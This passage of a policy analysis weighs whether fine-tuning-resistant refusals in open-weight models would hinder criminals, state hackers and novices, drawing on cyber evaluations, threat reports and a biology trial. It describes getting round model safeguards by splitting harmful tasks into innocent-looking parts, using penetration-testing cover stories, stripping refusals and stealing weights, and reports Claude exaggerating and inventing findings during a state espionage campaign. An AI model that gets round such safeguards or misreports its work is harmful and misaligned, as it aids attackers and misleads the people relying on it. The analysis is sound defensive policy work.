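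Criminals also appear to take an interest in new open-weight models quickly. A consultant quoted in GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test* said that within days of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. Forum talk is weak evidence of use, though, and GuidePoint sells security services.

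AI companies have more direct evidence, but only about their own products. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Joshua Saxe) cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using its agents at successive stages of an intrusion, and a Google report of attackers using models to write small programs during an operation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI report on fraudulent job applicants who used its models at each step of recruitment. These companies can examine conversations on their own servers, but they can't see what people do with downloaded models. Most well-documented cases could therefore involve closed models even if most criminals preferred open ones.

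The job applicants also show how misuse can succeed without a compliant model, since each request, such as one for a cover letter, looked innocent by itself. Brown and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. When asked 50 hazardous biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the questions were split up, the share of correct answers rose to as much as 51%, though part of the increase came from guessing, as the questions were multiple-choice. Durable refusals would not prevent this, because they can only block requests that the model recognises as harmful.

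### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far behind an attacker falls by using an open-weight model for hacking instead of a closed one. It matches each open model with a closed one that performs about equally well, then counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

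The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from work suitable for a data analyst to work that normally requires a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main one, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

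The American institute CAISI separately reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models.

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed by GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that they found it on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But CAISI also tested whether models could turn known flaws in a browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker who only needs to find flaws may therefore lose less by using an open model than one who needs the model to exploit them.

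Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month after GLM-5.2, did better but was still well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a real company with good security would be harder to attack. By October, GLM-5.3 had set a new best result for an open model in the security firm Irregular's tests, completing three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

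A gap measured in months can be misleading because progress is uneven. AISI's July comparison covers a period of rapid progress up to February 2026, and the institute warned that open models might not repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Another jump has happened since. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contains no planted flaw. If closed models improve sharply and open ones take the same number of months to catch up, an attacker confined to open models will be at a greater disadvantage in the meantime.

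### What a weaker model costs an attacker

Brown and colleagues give a useful definition of what a strong model adds. For a set of harmful tasks T,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes by getting round a strong model's safeguards, and r_weak is the share that a weaker but compliant model completes. A durable refusal can take away at most this difference, because the attacker still has the weaker model.

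For many tasks the difference is close to zero. The team found that internet searches and compliant open-weight models were enough to solve most existing tests of harmful requests. To get harder questions, they generated 4,800 candidates and kept only the roughly 1% that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. The weak models were from 2024, so presumably even fewer questions would remain if the team used today's compliant models. These results come from test questions rather than real crimes, but they suggest that an opportunist who wants a phishing email or simple malware would lose little by using an older model.

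Harder tasks are different. CAISI places models on a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. If the substitute is d points weaker, then

new odds = old odds × 10^(−d/400)

The next table uses an invented gap of 200 points. The last two columns are for a hypothetical attack with ten equally difficult steps, all of which must succeed. The outcome of each step is independent of the others.

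| Chance per step, stronger model | Chance per step, weaker model | Ten steps, stronger model | Ten steps, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 73% |
| 90% | 74% | 35% | 5% |
| 50% | 24% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The weaker model is nearly as good when each step is easy, but far worse at long attacks with difficult steps. This may help explain why AISI found a larger gap on simulated networks than on short tasks. Losing access to the best model would matter most to a criminal group that wanted the model to carry out a whole intrusion alone. A group with its own hackers could have them take over the steps where the model failed.

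Attackers can also make up for a weak model by trying more often. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 76%. But a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail at the same point every time. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack, and according to Martin, the NCSC considers current attack software noisy and easy to detect.

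In biology, it is less clear how much a malicious actor would lose by switching models. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other subjects, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives only a general gap of four to eight months, based on outside data. On a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Mythos Preview, a much smaller difference than in exploiting browser flaws. A biologist who mainly wanted scientific explanations might lose very little by switching to an open model. Neither score shows how well a model could guide laboratory work on a pathogen.

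### Models that rarely refuse

Some attackers have no refusals to bypass. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and dual-use biology tasks (ones with both harmless and harmful applications). The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test.

CAISI's results seem to conflict with this. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it kept refusing even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks and had no openly malicious purpose. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds more to stated intentions than to the nature of the work. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting similar work either, and GLM-5.3 usually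 accepted a cover story.

Making GLM-5.2's existing refusals permanent would therefore have done little to limit its use for hacking, since an attacker could have avoided them by not mentioning a malicious purpose. To stop this, Z.ai would have had to train the model to refuse hacking tasks whatever their stated purpose, including those that defenders need when they test their own systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem with their closed models by requiring organisations to register before using the ones that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer that publishes weights can't distinguish a security team from a criminal group after the download, so a refusal broad enough to stop one would also stop the other. Durable refusals are therefore less promising in hacking than in work on pathogens, where a developer could block the most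 dangerous requests with less harm to ordinary users.

### Why attackers may prefer a weaker private model

The provider of a capable closed model keeps records, which is a drawback for criminals that performance tests don't measure. Saxe argues that attackers who used leading models before June 2026 risked revealing their methods, goals and targets, even if they obtained fake accounts and persuaded the model to help, because investigators could later go through the logs. Saxe thinks this risk was serious enough to limit attackers' use of AI agents.

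Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed the dilemma because it was the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks by itself. An attacker could run it on eight high-end chips in a warehouse and leave no records with an AI company. Saxe also expected its refusals to be trivial to remove.

The choice can be put as a comparison. Let G be what a successful attack is worth, p_m the chance of success with a monitored model and p_w the chance with a weaker private one. Let d be the probability that the provider's records expose the attacker, and L the loss if they do. The attacker does better with the private model when

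d × L > (p_m − p_w) × G + the extra cost of running it

Suppose a successful attack is worth $100,000 and the monitored model raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. Using that model is then worth an extra $10,000 to the attacker. If exposure would cost the attacker the equivalent of $500,000, a 2% chance of exposure cancels that gain, before counting the cost of the chips.

Recent events fit parts of this argument. Saxe predicted a black market in access to strong open-weight models, and Luciferus appeared within about two months, though Sophos is not sure what it runs on. The rise in attacks that the NCSC noticed began soon after the release of GLM-5.3. But the agency also listed illegal resellers as a source of AI help, so evidently many attackers still accept the risk of using closed models, or reduce it by using someone else's account.

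Running a large model privately is also hard. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that more attackers hadn't adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggested that the models were difficult to run and that outside hosting companies might monitor their customers. Renting eight chips continuously at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,500 a month. An organised criminal group could afford that, but most opportunists would have to use someone else's service. The operator could keep records, and police might later seize the service.

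Saxe's argument is usually a reason to worry about open-weight models, but it also makes durable refusals more valuable. If careful criminals want privacy, resold access to a closed model is a poor replacement for a model they can run privately. If every strong open-weight model had durable refusals, these criminals would have to choose between an older private model and a newer monitored one. Some would choose the monitored model, and the company monitoring it would have a chance of noticing them.

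### When durability would make a difference

Durable refusals hinder an attacker only if the model that has them is clearly better than every alternative, or if all the leading open-weight developers have adopted them, so that the alternatives stop improving.

A simple formula covers both. Suppose that the best open-weight models improve steadily, and measure an attacker's disadvantage as the number of months by which the best compliant open model trails the best durable one. Let t be the number of months since durable refusals came into use, R the number of months it takes someone to break one and share the result, and K the number of months by which the best developer that declines to use them trails the leader. Then

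disadvantage = min(t, R, K)

The attacker can use the last model from before the change, which is t months behind; a durable model that somebody has since broken, which is R months behind; or the latest model from the developer that declines to make the change, which is K months behind. The attacker's disadvantage is the smallest of these three lags.

| Situation | t | R | K | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
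| One developer adopts, and its nearest rival is a month behind | 12 | 24 | 1 | 1 month |
| All developers adopt, after three months | 3 | 24 | No such developer | 3 months |
| All developers adopt, after three years | 36 | 24 | No such developer | 24 months |
| All adopt except one that is nine months behind | 36 | 24 | 9 | 9 months |
| All adopt, but the refusals last only a month | 36 | 1 | No such developer | 1 month |

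The formula does not account for closed models. An attacker with reliable access to one through a reseller may have no disadvantage apart from the risk of exposure.

A developer acting alone can expect only a small effect, because leads among open-weight models have been short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. Given those dates, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 would have been the strongest downloadable model for hacking for more than about six weeks.

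Yet even a short lead can matter if the leading model has crossed an important threshold. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target in the two institutes' 41 browser tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed some attacks in Anthropic's tests on the same part of the browser. The testers and methods differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But if Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 durable refusals that covered this work, criminals who wanted a private model to build browser attacks would have had no good option until another developer caught up or somebody broke the refusals.

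### The need for adoption by every leading developer

Lasting protection would require nearly all the leading developers to take part. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of adopting durable refusals, the chance that all five adopted them would be only 59%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. A developer far behind the others matters less, since K is then large, so an agreement could leave out such developers unless they might soon catch up.

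A developer that declined to make its refusals resistant to fine-tuning could attract security teams and other customers who dislike refusals, especially if the training damaged competing models. Each developer also has little reason to go first, because acting alone would mainly send attackers to a rival. An agreement among developers, or a rule that applied to all of them, would change these incentives.

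Z.ai's conduct suggests a leading Chinese developer might accept some restrictions, but not necessarily lasting ones. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights. But it released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under a permissive licence. The Next Web reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

When The Next Web examined government rules, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks reportedly did not cover open-weight models. Graham Webster of Stanford University said that Chinese rules focused more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. An effective agreement would probably have to include both countries, because the strongest open-weight models for hacking have recently been Chinese, and American companies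 could publish competitors.

A developer that stayed outside such an agreement might also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios reports that researchers at Graphistry thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though they did not present this as established. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If distillation works this well, such a developer could stay close behind the leaders at relatively low cost, keeping K small.

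Even if every developer adopted durable refusals, models already in circulation would be unaffected. Anyone who has GLM-5.3 could keep using it, along with the stripped copies that others have made, for any attack it can already carry out. In the formula, the disadvantage is zero on the day the developers adopt durable refusals and can grow by at most one month each month.

Durable refusals would therefore help most if developers adopted them before any of them published a model with a dangerous new ability. In hacking, the next such ability may be the one that solved AISI's hardest test. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, some could have it by about mid-2027. Defenders can use such a delay. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models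 became widely available. But if even one leading developer published a model with the new ability and only ordinary refusals, criminal groups would have permanent access to that ability, and the opportunists who buy from them would soon have access too.

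## What state programmes would lose

State programmes can use every route open to a criminal group, and the most capable can also train a strong model or steal the weights of a closed one. Durable refusals are therefore probably irrelevant to the few countries that lead in AI. This is less certain for governments that depend on other countries' models, and for hacking groups that work for a state without access to its best technology.

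The next table compares their options. The entries are inferences from likely costs and from what state-linked groups have done so far.

| Route | States that can train a leading model, or direct a firm that does | States that can alter a model but not train a leading one | Groups working for a state at arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Easy, and often unnecessary | Affordable, but specialists may be scarce | Depends on the group's own staff |
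| Training | Yes | A weaker or narrower model, perhaps | No, unless the state shares its own |
| Purchase | Yes, if necessary through front companies | Through resellers or false identities | Through resellers, pooled accounts or stolen access |
| Theft of weights | Possible for the most capable | Doubtful | Unlikely without the state's help |

### States that can train their own models

The United States and China clearly belong in the first group. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, planned to say in a speech on 3 November that China was "best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. His prepared remarks on Russia and Iran were about their hacking in general.

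Staying at the front is expensive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A state that is content to be some months behind can spend much less. Suppose that a model uses 40 billion weights for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above for fine-tuning, training it takes

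6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

With the same assumptions about rented chips, that is five million chip hours, which would cost about $10 million and keep roughly 2,300 chips busy for three months. By comparison, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes failed experiments, data or salaries. Many governments could afford this, but far fewer have the chips and a team that has done such a training run before.

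A government with authority over an AI company may not need to train anything, because the company probably has a version of its model from before the refusal training. If Z.ai or DeepSeek adopted durable refusals, the Chinese government could ask for that earlier version, while other governments would get only the published one. No government is publicly known to have done this, but a durable refusal could not prevent it. Durable refusals in Chinese models might therefore restrict other countries' programmes while barely affecting China's.

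### States that depend on other people's models

North Korea is a plausible example of a state that could alter a large model but not train a leading one. Any government could easily afford the computing needed to remove ordinary refusals, which costs a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3. A shortage of expertise is a more likely constraint, because a programme with excellent hackers may have nobody who has worked on training models.

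Such a programme has several ways to fill the gap, and its delay depends on the fastest:

delay = min(own, hired, shared)

Here "own" is the time a state programme's staff would need to remove the refusal, "hired" is the time the programme would need to find an outside specialist and get the work done, and "shared" is the time until somebody else releases a copy of the model with the refusal removed.

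Suppose the programme's own staff would need six months to strip a model's refusals and a hired specialist would need two. If a stripped copy appears publicly within a month, as happened with GLM-5.3, the programme is delayed by at most a month. If a durable refusal kept stripped copies out of circulation for a year, the programme would hire the specialist and lose two months. The refusal would last eleven months longer in public but delay the programme by only one more month. A refusal could cause a long delay only if it also withstood hired specialists.

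The programme might also train a narrow model, settle for an older one or use a closed one. American sanctions make it hard for Iranian and North Korean organisations to openly buy access to closed models, but state groups from both countries have used Google's Gemini.

### Groups at arm's length

Much state hacking is the work of contractors, semi-official groups and criminals whom a government tolerates or pays. A government may not trust them with its best models, and they may not want to wait for its help. A group working for China may therefore not have the best models that China's leading laboratories can build.

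*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups and state propaganda institutions. All the cases involved Anthropic's ordinary commercial models except one, in which somebody used a stronger model for illicit distillation.

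These groups evidently found the commercial models useful. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and a state group that ran its own model would not appear among them.

### Stealing the weights

A state could steal the weights of a leading closed model and avoid the cost of training one. The refusals are the only company safeguard that would come with the weights, so their resistance to fine-tuning could matter more after a theft than before it.

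Fine-tuning-resistant refusals would probably do little against a state. An organisation that can break into a leading AI company can usually find someone to alter a model. It might also steal a version that has no refusals, since developers keep early versions and make unrestricted ones for safety testing. To get any protection from durable refusals, a company would have to delete these versions or guard them more closely than the finished model.

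RAND's 2024 study of securing model weights identified 38 kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security, one for each level of attacker. It concluded that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. A company therefore cannot yet rely on security alone to stop those states from stealing its weights, but they are also the attackers best able to get around refusals that resist fine-tuning.

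There is little public evidence that states have tried this route. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) says that Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking and propaganda groups it tracks. Google can report only the attacks it notices, and a thief would try to avoid detection.

Google saw frequent attempts at distillation, mostly by private companies and researchers. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A state could copy useful abilities this way without stealing the model's weights, and the copy need not refuse any requests. It would still lack whatever the original refused to reveal, unless the state obtained that information elsewhere.

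### What state hackers have chosen to use

In November 2024 Reuters reported an early case in which researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights for intelligence work. China already had models of its own, so the researchers probably used Llama because it was free and easy to alter. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on a downloaded copy. The case shows that state researchers were able to fine-tune an open-weight model, but not that refusals had hindered them.

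The best-documented later case involved a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

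The group split each intrusion into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Its operators also pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and its operator spent two to ten minutes checking the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims, such as that it had obtained a working password.

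The group seems to have used Claude more for convenience than from need. It relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and Chinese state hackers broke into networks long before they had AI agents. The group could also have run a Chinese open-weight model privately, although the best open models were then several months behind. It evidently preferred Claude, despite the risk that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Its report does not include the evidence for attributing the group to the Chinese state.

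A durable refusal would not have stopped this operation, because the group deceived Claude and never had to alter its weights.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of their operations. Its February report gives examples. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to look up official email addresses, translate messages, debug malware and invent a persona that would convince a particular target. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, used it to research technical jobs and salaries at defence companies.

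Like the fraudulent job applicants' requests, many of these look like ordinary office work, so durability has little bearing on them.

UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week to correct code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions, but Gemini refused to help with tools that broke Google's rules. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Google does not report whether UNC795 abandoned the forbidden tools, wrote them by hand or got them from another model. The case therefore shows that a refusal can obstruct a state group, but not that the refusals delayed UNC795.

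The North Korean group APT45 was making heavier use of AI by May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described thousands of repetitive prompts in which the group examined known software flaws and tested exploits for them. Google thought this would give APT45 a larger stock of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing that a state group needed AI. But APT45 needed a capable model, and Google does not report that refusals slowed it down.

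The same report describes China-linked groups hiding their use of commercial models. One used software that combines accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another tried a program that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, which could give the group a supply of disposable accounts. Both groups could have downloaded a Chinese model for free, so their efforts suggest that the American models were worth the trouble, at least before stronger Chinese open-weight models appeared that summer.

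### Artex and the move towards cheap Chinese models

More recent evidence comes from Artex, the most prominent of the attack programs in the NCSC's November warning. A Chinese security engineer released it for free in summer 2026. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and Artex directs AI agents to scan a network, break in and copy data. It has no model of its own, so the user must connect one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

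The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both cybercriminals and nation-states were using it. The main text of the alert, which appears in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), is less specific and refers to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". The clearest link to a state comes from Microsoft, which Greig reports identified Chinese state-backed hackers as the users of Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. The FBI says the attack led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer systems.

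The developer withdrew Artex in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to similar programs.

According to the alert, Chinese models were the most common on the installations that attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network). These users had no refusals to remove, so making the existing refusals durable would have done little to hinder them, as with GLM-5.2.

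The FBI does not separate states from criminals in these findings, so state-backed users might choose differently. Greig also reports that Amazon found several Chinese-linked groups stealing credentials for AI models and using the stolen access to search for more. Some of these groups may be ordinary criminals, but any that are state-backed would be another example of stealing access to someone else's model instead of altering one.

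Other attackers use both frontier models and models on their own machines. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes one such system, which compared software before and after updates to work out which flaws had been fixed, then wrote and ran exploits without human help. Google did not link the attackers to a state, but it reported that a China-linked group was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. A group that mixes models could send harmless-looking work to a closed model and its most revealing requests to a private one. A durable refusal in the private model would then affect a small but important part of the operation.

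### Whether durability would cost states time or secrecy

Governments are unlikely to arrest their own hackers, so in that respect state hackers have less to fear from exposure than criminals do. But exposure can ruin an intelligence operation by alerting its targets and revealing its methods, so states have a reason to want a private model. Saxe emphasised the advantage of privacy when GLM-5.2 came out.

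Some state programmes appear to value this already. *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Google's finding that the practice helps the hackers stay hidden. Running a model inside a victim's network requires the model's weights, so an open-weight model is the natural choice. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, argues more generally that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

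If durable refusals became universal, a smaller programme would have to choose between a private model and a monitored one, much as a careful criminal group would. It could bring in an outside specialist to alter the private model, but then another person would know about the work. Secrecy would matter most to a clandestine chemical or biological weapons programme, which might keep its computers off the internet and could face serious diplomatic consequences if an AI company found its requests. However, the cases from Anthropic and Google that identify particular state groups concern hacking, so this is a possibility that no one has observed.

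No case described here shows that a durable refusal delayed a state, or how long an ordinary refusal delayed one. That is weak evidence that such delays never happen, because hardly any popular model has a durable refusal and outsiders rarely see what a state does with a private model. Better evidence would be captured logs or a defector's account of a programme's attempt to alter a model, including how long it took and what the staff did in the meantime.

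On the available evidence, states that can train models do not always give them to the people who carry out their operations, and those people often prefer a commercial product. This undermines one part of the usual argument. But these operators have generally got what they wanted by lying to the model, splitting up their requests or choosing a model that seldom refused, so durable refusals alone would probably delay most hacking by close to nothing. They could plausibly delay a smaller programme by weeks or months if it needs a private model for work that no cover story would make acceptable.

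## How much harm low-skill actors can do with a compliant model

Durable refusals would probably do little to stop states, and little to stop criminal groups unless nearly every leading developer adopted them. Most of their value would have to come from stopping people with less skill and money. The value of stopping these people depends on how much more harm they could do with a compliant model than without one.

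### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about novices comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that usually screen dangerous requests, so the first group had something close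 to a compliant model.

Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

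The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, which together form the core of the process.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Access to models did not have a statistically significant effect on the main result. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where model users also succeeded about six days sooner. That difference was significant among regular attendees, but one positive result among so many comparisons could be due to chance.

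Model users also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher among model users than among the other participants.

After the trial, the team combined the results in a statistical model because the numbers were small. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical single task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but they may not have helped at all, and they are unlikely to have tripled a novice's chances.

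The main comparison had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result is poor evidence that the models made no difference.

### What the trial implies for refusals

The combined estimate also limits how much good a durable refusal could have done. If a compliant model multiplies the chance of success by r, then blocking it can prevent at most this share of the successes:

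1 − 1/r

The share is 24% for the central estimate of 1.32 and 57% for the top of the range, 2.35. It is zero for any value of 1 or less, because the model did not help. Even these figures assume that the novice has no other model to turn to.

Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone, so a durable refusal could not have stopped them. Their success is evidence against the assumption that novices always fail. Growing cells was much easier than expected, even though it depends on practical know-how such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected.

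The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one combined project. Some of the tasks were simpler than the real work. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial's rules forbade.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. When the trial began, participants had models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, as AISI estimates they do in general, anyone could download a model as good as most of these by spring 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that novices could do with the best models.

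Better models might fix some of the problems that held the participants back, but not others. Newer models may be less likely to recommend the wrong DNA sequences and materials, as these models often did. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Many model users also made limited use of the models, and about 40% never uploaded a photograph for one to examine. However, neither uploading more images nor using the models more heavily predicted success at growing cells.

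### Novices and experts

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more from a model than novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. That would explain why models do well on tests written by experts and have helped trained researchers in other studies, but helped these beginners so little. It would also undermine the view that novices gain the most.

The trial could not test this explanation because it included no experts. Prior biology experience did not noticeably change how much the models helped with growing cells, but nearly all participants had very little of it. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants.

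A trial to assess durable refusals would need to include trained biologists as well as novices. It would also need to compare the newest model with an older compliant one, because durable refusals could remove at most the difference between the two. This trial compared having a model with having none, which gives a higher figure.

### Ability without skill in hacking

Computer crime offers more evidence that real attackers can do harm without much skill. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, separates ability, what a person can get done, from skill, what they know how to do. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Attacks of that kind took skill. Later, so-called script kiddies did damage using programs that other people had written and that they did not understand. Schneier argues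 that AI is widening the gap between skill and ability faster than earlier tools did.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a ransomware seller in Britain who apparently could not write the difficult parts of the software alone. The seller used Claude to build several versions and offered them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The Chinese undergraduates in Anthropic's 2026 report, who were outside the usual criminal and intelligence groups, also used Claude to produce exploits. These cases suggest that poor programming skill no longer reliably stops people from making attack tools. They are weaker evidence about harm, since the price of a program does not show what its buyers did with it. Both cases also involved a closed model, so durable refusals in open-weight models would not have affected them.

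In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC predicted how much AI would improve each class of attacker over the following two years. Its four grades, from lowest to highest, were "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift".

| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states and organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
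| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Removing stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The less-skilled class was predicted to improve more than organised crime in the first three rows, but someone who starts from a low base can improve a great deal and still be unskilled. The prediction also included no help for novices in moving through a network, the stage when an attacker spreads from one compromised computer to the rest of an organisation. Without that help, a novice might steal one employee's password but could not easily shut down a company.

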